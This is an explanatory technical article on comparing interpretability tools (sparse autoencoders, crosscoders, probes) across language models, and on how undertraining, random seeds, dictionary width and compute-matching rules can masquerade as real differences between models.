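# Telling undertraining from real differences when comparing interpretability tools across models

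## Interpretability tools that are themselves trained

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its output, using the numbers it computes along the way. A language model computes thousands of these numbers per word, and few of them mean anything to a person individually. Researchers therefore train a second, smaller network on them, usually a sparse autoencoder, crosscoder or probe, and study that network instead. Each of these tools has its own training data, starting point and stopping point. When one shows a difference between two language models, the models may really differ, or the tool may have been closer to fully trained on one of them.

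### Activations and the dictionaries trained on them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that every layer changes. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. The activations that pass from layer to layer have 512 numbers each in Pythia-70M, a small open model common in this research, and 2,304 in Google's Gemma-2-2B. The subject model is the language model whose activations a researcher interprets. Its weights stay fixed while the tool trains.

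Single numbers in an activation tend to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a model stores more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This can work only if few concepts are active on any one token. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) relied on this sparsity in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They ran Pythia models over the Pile, a large public text collection, and saved the activations at a chosen layer. Then they trained a network with one hidden layer to reproduce each activation using only a few hidden units at a time.

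That network is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. If x is the activation, z the list of hidden-unit strengths and x̂ the copy, a standard version computes

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, E and D are matrices, and a and b are constant vectors that the SAE also learns. Each hidden unit is a feature (many papers write "latent"). Its row in E, the encoder direction, determines when the feature becomes active, and its column in D, the decoder direction, is what it adds to the copy. The whole set of learned directions is the dictionary, which may hold a few thousand features or several million.

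Copying alone would not make z sparse, so the training loss has to force it. The older form adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the feature strengths:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse copy. The penalty also makes the values of active features too small, even after perfect training. A comment on an early post from an AI safety company, Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, illustrates this with a single feature that has to reproduce the number 2. If the loss is the squared error plus the size of the guess, (g − 2)² + g, the best guess is 1.5, which is a quarter too small.

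Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest feature strengths on each token, sets the rest to zero, and trains on the copying error alone:

z = TopK(E(x − b)), with L = ‖x − x̂‖²

The researcher now sets the number of active features directly, and nothing pulls their strengths toward zero. A popular variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit across a whole batch, so some tokens can use more features than others.

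Training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed, and adjusts them batch by batch to lower the loss. The training budget is the total number of activation tokens used, and it varies widely between projects. The SAEs in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) trained for 7,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, about 28.7 million tokens in total. Those in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) trained for 31,250 steps of 32,000 tokens, or one billion. A table of SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) includes public releases trained on 8.2 billion tokens and one with no stated budget. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens to train a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4.

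### Crosscoders and probes

An SAE covers one set of activations. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended the idea to several layers or models at once. For two models reading the same text, with activations x₁ and x₂, a crosscoder computes one common list of feature strengths and two copies:

z = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + a)

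x̂₁ = D₁z + b₁ and x̂₂ = D₂z + b₂

The loss adds both copying errors to a penalty in which each feature's strength counts in proportion to the combined length of its two decoder directions. Those lengths are also what researchers read afterwards. If feature i has a long decoder direction for model 2 and one of nearly zero length for model 1, it looks like something that only model 2 represents. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write the comparison as

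Δᵢ = ½ (1 + (‖d₂ᵢ‖ − ‖d₁ᵢ‖) / max(‖d₁ᵢ‖, ‖d₂ᵢ‖))

which is 0 for a feature of model 1 only, 1 for a feature of model 2 only, and about 0.5 when both use it equally.

A probe is simpler, and it needs labels. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 sentences, damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a linear classifier to tell the originals from the damaged versions. The classifier's only input was the subject model's activation h at the last token. It assigns the probability p = σ(w·h + b) that a sentence is grammatical, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses w and b to minimise

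−(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | sᵢ) + α‖w‖²

The sum runs over the N labelled sentences, where sᵢ is a sentence and yᵢ is its label. α controls the penalty on large weights. Wang and colleagues trained the probe on 80% of the data, used the remaining 20% to choose α, and then scored the probe on separate human-written benchmarks.

For a given α, the probe's loss has a single minimum, so two runs trained to convergence on the same examples learn the same probe. A probe is undertrained mainly when it has too few labelled examples. An SAE's loss has many local minima. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) attributes the disagreement between SAE runs to these minima.

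Researchers already use probes to compare models. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tracks probe accuracy on held-out trials across seven pretraining checkpoints and the released base model of OLMo 3 32B. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tests probes for 25 models on 67 grammar datasets. The probes succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets for the smallest model, Pythia-14m, and on 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. Model size was the best predictor of the success rate. Larger models may well represent grammar more clearly, but they also usually have longer activation vectors. Their probes therefore have more weights to fit, which could help or hurt depending on the number of examples.

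### Measuring the copy

The most direct measure of an SAE is the fraction of variance unexplained, FVU. It divides the copying error by the error of a trivial copy that always gives the average activation x̄:

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

A perfect copy has an FVU of 0, and the trivial copy has an FVU of 1. Some papers instead report 1 − FVU, the fraction of variance explained, which *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) calls explained variance.

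Loss recovered measures the copy by its effect on the subject model. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, define it as

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the subject model's ordinary loss at predicting the next token, H* its loss when x̂ replaces x, and H₀ its loss when zeros replace x. This measure flatters. Putting zeros in the middle of a model wrecks its predictions, so H₀ is very high and even a poor copy recovers most of the distance. The 16-million-feature SAE of Gao and colleagues recovered 98.2%. With its copy in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

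Neither measure is very informative without L0, the average number of features active on a token. An SAE can copy its input more accurately when more features are active, so differences in FVU between SAEs with different L0 mostly reflect the difference in L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training SAEs at a range of L0 values between 20 and 200.

A dictionary may also hold features that never become active. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead if it has been inactive for 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE with countermeasures. Extra training does not reliably revive dead features, because an inactive unit in a ReLU network receives no gradient, the signal training uses to adjust weights. Two SAEs of the same nominal width can therefore have very different numbers of working features.

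### When are two features the same?

Features have no natural order. Feature 12 of one dictionary may correspond to feature 9,041 of another, so comparing dictionaries requires matching their features first. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine between two features' directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Conjecture used the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS), which is the average cosine similarity between each feature in one dictionary and its closest feature in the other. This score can be misleadingly high because several features can have the same closest match. For example, suppose dictionaries A and B have two features each. A1 has cosines of 0.9 with B1 and 0.3 with B2, and A2 has cosines of 0.8 with B1 and 0.4 with B2. Both of A's features are closest to B1, so the MMCS is 0.85 even though B2 has no close match in A.

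The Hungarian algorithm prevents this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine, here A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, with an average of 0.65. Paulo and Belrose run it once on encoder directions and once on decoder directions. They count a feature as shared if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines reach 0.7. MMCS and the Hungarian pairing gave similar results on their dictionaries, so the flaw in MMCS may matter little in practice.

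Papers agree more on the 0.7 threshold than on the terms defined with it. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports shared features in the strict sense and also a looser "fraction paired", which needs only one decoder cosine above 0.7. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also uses only decoder directions, and estimates the probability that a feature reappears in a run with another seed. Two features with a high decoder cosine may still affect the output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), whose experiments include the vision model DINOv2, recommends counting both the matched pairs that have a high decoder cosine and those that pass a test of their effect on the output.

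All these cosines are meaningful only if both dictionaries describe the same activation space, as two SAEs trained on one layer of one model do. Directions in two unrelated models are not comparable, even if the vectors have the same number of dimensions, so researchers have to match features another way, such as by the text that activates them.

### Where a measured difference comes from

If someone trains one SAE on each of two models and gets different numbers, part of the difference may be real, because one model's activations may be harder to describe with a few directions at a time.

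Part of a measured difference between models may arise because one tool is closer than the other to convergence, the point at which further training no longer changes the result. Equal training budgets do not prevent this. Cunningham and colleagues, who trained on 5 to 50 million activations, noticed that larger dictionaries took longer to converge, and according to scaling laws for dictionaries, the size needed to reach a given error depends on the size of the subject model.

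Conjecture's post contains an early suspected case of undertraining, though it compares SAEs with different dictionary sizes on one small six-layer transformer, not SAEs on two language models. On artificial data, SAEs recovered the true features almost completely. On the transformer, SAEs with different dictionary sizes often learned quite different features. The post lists several possible explanations, including noise in real activations, dictionaries that were too small, and features that had not converged although the loss nearly had. A co-author later wrote of the language-model results, "I strongly suspect they were undertrained." The post doesn't include a longer training run of the same SAEs that could confirm this suspicion.

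The random seed also affects which features an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and the two shared only 42% of their features. For a wider dictionary on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. The overlap between runs that differ only in seed is called the seed baseline. If two runs on the original model overlap by 42%, then a 40% overlap between the dictionaries of that model and its fine-tuned version would not be evidence of change. Using the same seed can also inflate agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, and they suspect that this helped another team match features between neighbouring layers.

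Finally, the loss can introduce a bias that more training can't remove. The L1 penalty shrinks feature strengths, as in the toy case above. Minder and colleagues showed that in a crosscoder it can also create features that falsely appear to belong to only one model.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Let an SAE on model A and an SAE on model B have the same width and L0, and let their error fall with training as

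FVU(T) = 0.10 + c/√T

where T is the budget in millions of tokens, c is 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B. Both SAEs approach the same floor of 0.10, but B's approaches it more slowly. The last two columns change one thing each, raising the floor of one model to 0.15.

| Budget (million tokens) | FVU, A | FVU, B | Gap (B − A) | Gap if B's floor is 0.15 | Gap if A's floor is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
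| 25 | 0.140 | 0.220 | 0.080 | 0.130 | 0.030 |
| 400 | 0.110 | 0.130 | 0.020 | 0.070 | −0.030 |
| 2,500 | 0.104 | 0.112 | 0.008 | 0.058 | −0.042 |

If the floors are equal, the gap is due to undertraining. It shrinks toward zero as the budget grows, so anyone who stopped at 25 million tokens would report a difference that doesn't exist. If B's floor is 0.15, the gap also shrinks but settles at 0.05. If A's floor is 0.15, the small budget gives the wrong winner, and the order flips at 64 million tokens. Someone with only the first row can't tell which of these cases applies.

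A convergence check trains the tool further to see whether the reported number still changes. It would show that the 25-million-token result had not converged, but its threshold is easy to set too loosely. Going from 2,500 to 5,000 million tokens lowers A's FVU by about 0.001 and B's by about 0.004, so a researcher who accepts any change below 0.005 would call both SAEs converged and report the gap of 0.008 as real. Testing the gap directly would show that it falls by almost 30% over the same interval. The check also holds only for the quantity tested. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs on Gemma-2-2B came close to the reconstruction quality of a 500-million-token reference after 5 million tokens. In one design, however, they shared only 2% of features with the reference at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million.

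A token-budget sweep trains the same tool at several budgets and reports the gap between models at each. In the example, plotting the gap against 1/√T gives a straight line, and its value at 1/√T = 0 is the difference between the floors (0, 0.05 or −0.05). The formula for a real curve is unknown, so the extrapolation is a guess that improves with a wider range of budgets. Saving checkpoints from one long run takes less compute, and Karvonen and colleagues did this for two SAE designs between 0 and 500 million tokens. But many recipes lower the learning rate near the end, so a checkpoint at 50 million tokens may differ from a finished run of 50 million. A sweep can rule out undertraining as the whole explanation of a gap. It can't show that the rest of the gap comes from the models, since a biased loss or a dictionary too small for one of them would also leave a gap. Repeated seeds are still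 necessary, because if FVU varied by 0.01 from seed to seed, the gap of 0.008 in the last row would not be evidence of a difference.

Compute matching gives the compared tools equal resources under a stated rule, which rules out the simple case where one tool had a larger budget. But every row of the table already compares the tools at equal tokens, and the artifact still appears. B's SAE needs 225 million tokens, nine times as many as A's, to come as close to its floor as A's does at 25 million. Matching on FVU would allow different token counts and permit a fair comparison of something else, such as the features, but FVU itself would then no longer be a result.

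The result can also depend on which rule is chosen. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of different widths on the same data and noted that the widest used far more computation. Lindsey and colleagues compared one crosscoder over all layers of an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. The crosscoder had lower loss for the same total number of features, but the separate SAEs did better for the same training computation, by a factor of about two at large budgets.

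## What equal training means for models and dictionaries of different sizes

Larger dictionaries take longer to converge. Most later work on this relies on measurements by Gao and colleagues, who trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-2 small and on a series of models with GPT-4's architecture.

### Loss at a compute budget and loss at convergence

Gao and colleagues used two stopping rules. Under one, they looked for the lowest copying error that a given amount of computation can buy, which they write L(C). An SAE chosen this way may stop well before convergence if the same computation does more good in a wider dictionary. Under the other, they trained a dictionary of fixed size until its error had all but stopped falling. This gives L(N), the error at convergence. For SAEs on GPT-4 with k = 32 active features, their fitted formula for it comes to about

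L(n) = 1.49 · n^(−0.163) + 0.20

where n is the number of features and L is the same quantity as FVU. Going from 131,072 features to eight times as many lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.36, and the 0.20 remains at any size.

L(C) comes from language model training, where people want good predictions and don't much care about the weights behind them. But people train SAEs to get the features themselves, so Gao and colleagues called L(C) "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs and suggested a token budget somewhere between the two rules for practical use.

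Some of the best-known dictionaries nevertheless followed L(C). In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and chose the number of steps for the largest one to minimise loss at a fixed compute budget. In their tests, the best number of features rose somewhat faster with compute than the best number of steps, so larger compute budgets meant fewer tokens per feature. Gao and colleagues also stopped training their 16-million-feature SAE before reaching L(N), because they lacked the compute.

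The two stopping rules also require different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights). The best rate for L(N) was about a quarter of that for L(C). The largest rate at which training still converged fell as 1/√n, where n is the dictionary's width, so making a dictionary eight times as wide reduces this maximum to about a third.

Using the same training settings therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) keeps its settings fixed across dictionary sizes so that it can attribute differences mainly to size. But one learning rate can't be the best for every size, and if the token budget is also fixed, the widest SAE is probably the furthest from convergence. Some of the differences attributed to size may then come from training.

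### Tokens needed by larger dictionaries

In Gao and colleagues' runs, the number of tokens to convergence grew roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of features. An SAE with eight times as many features therefore needs about 3.5 times the tokens on GPT-2 small and 3.9 times on GPT-4. Both exponents are rough because the token count depends on the learning rate, and the team tried only a coarse set of rates. In GPT-2 small, SAEs on earlier layers also needed noticeably more tokens.

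Gao and colleagues concluded that this trend "must break at some point", because if tokens grow more slowly than features, each feature learns from fewer and fewer examples. Templeton and colleagues inferred a steeper rule from how often concepts occur in text. They searched their dictionaries for features dedicated to particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and checked how often each name occurs in text resembling the training data. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. They reasoned that if an SAE has to see a concept some fixed number of times to learn it, the data needed is proportional to the number of features, so eight times the features would need eight times the tokens.

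These estimates can both be right. Gao and colleagues' exponent describes the total copying error. The rarest features contribute very little to that error, so it could level off while they are still changing.

*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) trained 96 BatchTopK SAEs, with an average of 32 active features, on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B. The SAEs varied in width, total number of training tokens, and how many of those tokens were distinct rather than repeats. The table gives the best fraction of variance explained for each width and budget.

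| Training tokens | 16k features | 32k | 64k | 128k | Gap, 128k − 16k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 0.639 | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.673 | 0.034 |
| 640 million | 0.652 | 0.680 | 0.700 | 0.711 | 0.059 |
| 1.28 billion | 0.653 | 0.681 | 0.703 | 0.720 | 0.067 |

The narrowest SAE had practically converged by 640 million tokens, while the widest was still improving at 1.28 billion. Stopping at 128 million would have halved the reported benefit of width. No runs were repeated with different seeds, but the pattern looks too regular to be seed noise. A scaling formula can miss this effect. The one Koriagin and colleagues fitted adds separate terms for width and data, so for fresh activations it implies the same gap between widths at every budget, but the measured gap doubled. Its errors are largest in the corners of the grid where this matters, including the widest SAE at the smallest budget.

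They also found that the number of distinct activations an SAE needs roughly doubles each time its width doubles, from 20 million at 16k features to 160 million at 128k. Beyond that number, repeats were nearly as good as fresh data. Rare features show why distinct data matters. If a feature occurs on a fraction p of tokens, and the tokens are independent, the chance that U distinct activations never include it is (1 − p)^U. For a feature that occurs once in ten million tokens, that chance is 14% when U is 20 million and practically zero when U is 160 million. Repeating the data can't add a missing feature, so two SAEs trained on the same number of tokens may still have had unequal chances to learn it.

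Gao and colleagues fitted their law at a single layer of GPT-4. In *The Geometric Wall* (2026), Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues fitted the same kind of law to each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 public SAEs, and found that the benefit of extra width varied a good deal from layer to layer. The training budgets of these SAEs also differ, from 4 to 16 billion tokens according to *Gemma Scope* (2024), with more for wider dictionaries. The million-feature dictionaries are 64 times as wide as the 16k ones but were trained on only four times as many tokens, while an exponent of 0.65 would call for 15 times as many. This doesn't prove that the widest SAEs are undertrained, since 4 billion tokens may be far more than the narrow ones need. But the mismatch is why Zaher and colleagues describe their results as a property of the released SAEs and not of SAEs matched on convergence.

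### Larger subject models

Gao and colleagues also compared subject models of different sizes within the GPT-4 series. With k fixed at 32, larger models needed more features to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as features were added.

Koriagin and colleagues' results on open models support the same conclusion. They trained TopK SAEs with 32k features on middle layers of three Qwen3 models, using 1.28 billion tokens for each. The SAE explained 79.6% of the variance for Qwen3-1.7B and 74.3% for Qwen3-8B. More training probably wouldn't close this gap by much, because their SAE of the same width on Llama gained less than 0.1 percentage points when the budget doubled from 640 million tokens to 1.28 billion. But they trained the Qwen SAEs with only one total budget, so this remains uncertain for Qwen.

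The exponents 0.6 and 0.65 also can't be used to convert a token budget for Qwen3-1.7B into one for Qwen3-8B at the same dictionary width, because each describes dictionaries of different sizes trained on similar activations.

### Operations per token and firings per feature

An SAE with n features on activations of length d has an encoder and a decoder with d × n weights each. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, two to compute the copy and four to compute the gradients. The total is therefore

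operations per token ≈ 6 × 2dn = 12dn

The expansion factor is the ratio n/d. If it is fixed at e, then n = e·d and training takes 12·e·d² compute per token. Gemma-2-2B's activations are 4.5 times as long as Pythia-70M's, so an SAE with the same expansion factor needs about 20 times as much compute per token. If tokens to convergence grow as n^0.6 and no other difference between the two models matters, the whole run needs about 50 times as much compute.

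The factor of 12 assumes that the computer multiplies every weight. Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips inactive features, so only the encoder's forward pass is computed in full, which reduces computation by up to a factor of six. Neither figure includes running the subject model to produce the activations. At two operations per weight, a full forward pass through a model with two billion weights takes about 4 billion operations per token, several times the computation needed to train a modest SAE on that token.

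The number of examples that each feature learns from is just as easy to estimate. On each token, k of the n features are active, so over T tokens the average feature fires

T × k / n

times. For 50 million tokens, k = 64 and n = 65,536, this is about 49,000. That sounds like plenty, but few features are average. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of the firing rate has a roughly Gaussian distribution, so a minority of very busy features pulls the mean far above the median. Suppose, for illustration, that one standard deviation of this distribution is a factor of ten. The median feature then fires about 3,400 times, and some 1,500 of the 65,536 features fire fewer than 35 times in the whole run.

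Rare features converge last, partly because the copying error in a TopK SAE changes a feature's weights only on tokens where the feature is active, so a rare feature gets few corrections. Mistakes in a rare feature also add to the error on few tokens, so getting common features right lowers the loss fastest. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out that in an idealised case where every true feature is either on or off, the loss is lowest when the dictionary's n places go to the n most frequent features.

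The loss curve can thus look flat while thousands of rare features are still changing. Gao and colleagues saw something similar in their largest SAE, where features matching a set of labelled concepts began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens. Undertraining is a more likely explanation for a difference between two models when that difference depends on rare features, such as a concept that only one model seems to represent, than when it depends on common ones.

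### Six matching rules

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) argues that if all networks are analysed with identical SAE configurations, the relative differences will be meaningful even if the absolute numbers are not. Its supporting experiment used small networks with 64 hidden neurons on an artificial task, and found that with a suitable sparsity penalty, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. This is decent evidence for comparing networks of the same size. But the configuration cannot be identical for subject models of different sizes, because their SAEs can match in width or in expansion factor, but not both.

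The next table shows how much the choice can matter. Model A has activations of length 1,024 and model B of length 4,096. A's SAE has 16,384 features and trains on 100 million tokens, and k is 32 throughout. Each later row applies a different rule to B.

| SAE and rule | Features | Tokens (millions) | Mean firings per feature | Operations (A = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16,384 | 100 | 195,000 | 1 |
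| B, equal tokens and width | 16,384 | 100 | 195,000 | 4 |
| B, equal tokens and expansion | 65,536 | 100 | 49,000 | 16 |
| B, equal operations and width | 16,384 | 25 | 49,000 | 1 |
| B, equal operations and expansion | 65,536 | 6.25 | 3,100 | 1 |
| B, equal expansion, tokens scaled by n^0.6 | 65,536 | 230 | 112,000 | 37 |

If two SAEs are trained on the same number of tokens, a difference between them cannot come from one having trained longer, but it can still come from one converging more slowly. Equal token budgets are the usual choice even when the SAEs differ in width. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, by default train SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 features on the same 500 million tokens. If the token budget grew with width to the power of 0.6, the wider SAEs would get 2.3 times as many tokens as the narrower ones.

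Equal width prevents scores from rising just because one dictionary offers more candidates. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a study of image data, scores how well features match labelled concepts. The score rose steadily between 128 and 4,096 features even for untrained SAEs. But a fixed width gives a larger model fewer features per activation dimension. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, used the same widths, L0 targets, learning rate and batch size for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Activations have 640 dimensions in the smallest model and 5,376 in the largest, so a 16k dictionary has an expansion factor of about 26 in the smallest and 3 in the largest.

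Dead features can also make the working widths unequal. About 2% of the features were dead in Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE, and 65% in their largest. In theory, a common concept that varies continuously could also use up many features. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a dictionary with room for 100 million features learned only 3 million distinct ones because of this, though they leave open whether real SAEs behave this way.

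With equal expansion factors, the larger model's dictionary is no longer smaller relative to the length of its activations. But its SAE has more features to train, so each one fires less often over the same number of tokens. Matching expansion factors also assumes that the number of concepts in a model grows in proportion to the length of its activations, for which there is little evidence. The choice between equal width and equal expansion also arises outside ordinary SAEs. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), whose dictionaries describe a model's output layer instead of its activations, compares Qwen3.5-9B with Qwen3.5-2B at equal dictionary size and notes that the larger model then has half the expansion factor.

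Equal operations is the right rule for allocating a fixed amount of compute, since it stops a design from winning just because it uses more. It is a risky rule for comparing subject models. In the table, equal operations and equal expansion together leave B's features with 64 times fewer firings than A's, which would make a difference between the two dictionaries very hard to interpret. The operation count also depends on the software and the counting convention. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) puts the forward pass of a TopK SAE at d(n + k), because its decoder uses only the k active features. A dense decoder would nearly double that count.

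Equal L0 removes the advantage of having more features active per token. Koriagin and colleagues saw this advantage on Llama when comparing two SAEs with the same width and 640 million training tokens. A JumpReLU SAE, in which each feature has its own learned threshold, explained 76% of the variance with about 100 active features per token, while a TopK SAE explained 68% with 32. They declined to rank the designs because of this difference in L0. But equal L0 doesn't ensure that the limit on active features is equally tight for both models. If a larger model represents more concepts on each token, the same k forces its SAE to leave more of them out. Across widths, equal L0 also means that a smaller fraction of the wider dictionary is active on each token. For this reason, *Learning to Read Out* (2026) treats raw L0 as not comparable across widths and adds the percentage of the dictionary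 that is active.

Finally, matching SAEs on reconstruction error rules out overall accuracy as the explanation for a difference in features, but a wide undertrained SAE can have nearly the same error as a narrow converged one. In Koriagin and colleagues' grid, the 128k dictionary explained 67.3% of the variance after 128 million tokens, and the 32k dictionary explained 68.0% after 640 million. The 32k dictionary had stopped improving by that point, while the 128k dictionary gained almost five percentage points with further training. Across subject models, equal error also usually requires a wider dictionary or a higher L0 for the larger model, which brings back the problems of unequal width and sparsity.

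### Switch SAEs under two rules

*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) compares the same two designs under two of these rules and reaches opposite conclusions. A Switch SAE consists of several small SAEs, called experts, and a router that sends each activation to one of them. This lets it hold many features while using only a fraction of its weights on any token. The main comparison was on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and every SAE trained on about 820 million tokens.

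To compare SAEs at equal operations, Mudide and colleagues gave an ordinary TopK SAE 24,576 features and gave each expert of the Switch SAE the same number. With eight experts, the Switch SAE had 196,608 features in total. It had lower error than the TopK SAE across the tested range of L0 values, and it recovered more of the subject model's loss. In separate scaling runs, Switch SAEs often matched the error of TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the computation.

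In the equal-width comparison, the experts split the 24,576 features between them, and the TopK SAE was now consistently better. Its lead varied with where in the model the activations came from. With eight experts and k = 64, the TopK SAE explained 98.9% of the variance in layer 8's main activations and the Switch SAE explained 98.7%. At the output of that layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately, they explained 78.2% and 73.3%. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features each, they explained 96.1% and 95.5%.

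Undertraining is unlikely to explain either result. At equal operations and an L0 of 32, the average feature fired about 1.07 million times in the TopK SAE and 133,000 times in the eight-expert Switch SAE. The Switch SAE did better with an eighth of the examples per feature, so longer training would more likely have increased its advantage than erased it. At equal width, where the TopK SAE did better, the average firing counts are the same. Mudide and colleagues suggest that the Switch SAE does worse there because a feature that occurs with many different topics has to be duplicated in several experts. In their Switch SAEs, 5 to 10% of features had a near-copy with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with almost none in the TopK SAEs. These results favor the Switch SAE for a lab with a fixed amount of computing power, but someone who wants the most accurate reconstruction from a given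 number of features would do better with TopK.

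## Agreement between random seeds rises with training

An SAE's dictionary width, the number of features it can use per token and its training budget all affect how well it reconstructs its input. They also affect the seed baseline, which is the share of its features that a second run with a different random seed also learns. This baseline changes with training, often long after the reconstruction error has levelled off.

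### Two runs on one model

The best-known seed baselines, 42% for Pythia-160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B, come from Paulo and Belrose. Their Pythia SAEs had 32,768 features and were trained on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile to reconstruct the output of the sixth MLP. Most features had either a close partner in the other SAE or nothing similar. The average cosine was 0.72 for features given the same partner by the encoder and decoder matchings, and 0.33 for the rest.

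Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs with other seeds. With two SAEs, 58% of the features in one had no partner in the other. With nine, about 35% of the features in one SAE still had no partner in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline better than one that falls to zero, so some features might stay unmatched no matter how many seeds are added. But all nine runs had the same training budget, so the curve can't show whether those features would have had partners after more training.

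More training may increase the overlap between seeds. When Paulo and Belrose changed the settings of the Pythia SAEs one at a time, the overlap rose with training time and fell as the dictionary got wider and as more features could be active on each token. The 42% overlap therefore depends on the SAEs' training settings as well as on Pythia.

This makes the contrast with Llama hard to interpret. The paper gives no token count for the Llama SAEs, so their training budget may not have matched that of the Pythia SAEs. The Llama SAEs also had four times as many features (131,072) and were trained on a different text collection, RedPajama V2. Since a wider dictionary lowers the overlap even on Pythia alone, width probably explains some of the drop from 42% to 30%. Gao and colleagues estimated for GPT-4 that the tokens needed for convergence grow as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. If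 that holds here, the Llama SAEs would need about 2.5 times as many tokens, or about 20 billion, to be as close to convergence as the Pythia SAEs were at 8 billion. This estimate ignores any difference between the models themselves.

The figures are also less precise than they look. An earlier post by EleutherAI, the research group where both authors worked, reported an overlap of 53% for the same layer, width, token budget and cosine threshold. The post and the paper therefore differ by 11 points, almost as much as the 12-point difference between Pythia and Llama. This makes the comparison weak evidence that larger models have less reproducible features, though that may well be true.

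### Different starting weights and shared ones

Karl Li measured the effect of the training budget more directly in an appendix to *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*. Li trained eight SAEs on 200 million activations from layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 32 active per token. Six runs had different starting weights. The other two had the same starting weights but saw the data in different orders. Li saved checkpoints throughout and kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so an early checkpoint is the same as a finished run with a smaller budget.

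Li measures overlap as the share of features whose decoder direction has a cosine above 0.9 with some direction in the other SAE. This threshold is much stricter than the usual 0.7, so the numbers are not comparable with the 42% above. Between runs with different starting weights, which began as unrelated dictionaries, the overlap rose with training and reached 0.198 at 200 million activations. Between the two runs that shared their starting weights, and so began as identical dictionaries, it fell to 0.300.

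If the starting weights eventually stopped mattering, the rising and falling curves would meet. They were still 0.10 apart at the end, so the starting weights still mattered. The gap between the curves could serve as a convergence check that needs only one extra run, but it may never close completely because an SAE can settle in a local minimum near its starting point. Only one pair shared starting weights, so its curve gives little information about how much such pairs vary.

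The ordinary measures did not reveal this. At the end of training, the fraction of variance unexplained ranged from 0.1090 to 0.1094 across the eight SAEs, and no SAE had more than two dead features. Li concluded that a match rate depends on the training budget as well as the model.

Two smaller experiments in the same appendix help separate the effect of the number of tokens from that of the variety of the data. SAEs with only 2,048 features and 25 active per token reached an overlap of 0.307 between seeds after 101 million activations, which is higher than the wide SAEs reached after twice as many. But each feature in the narrow SAEs had fired about 1.2 million times on average, compared with 390,000 in the wide ones, so by that count the narrow SAEs had trained for longer.

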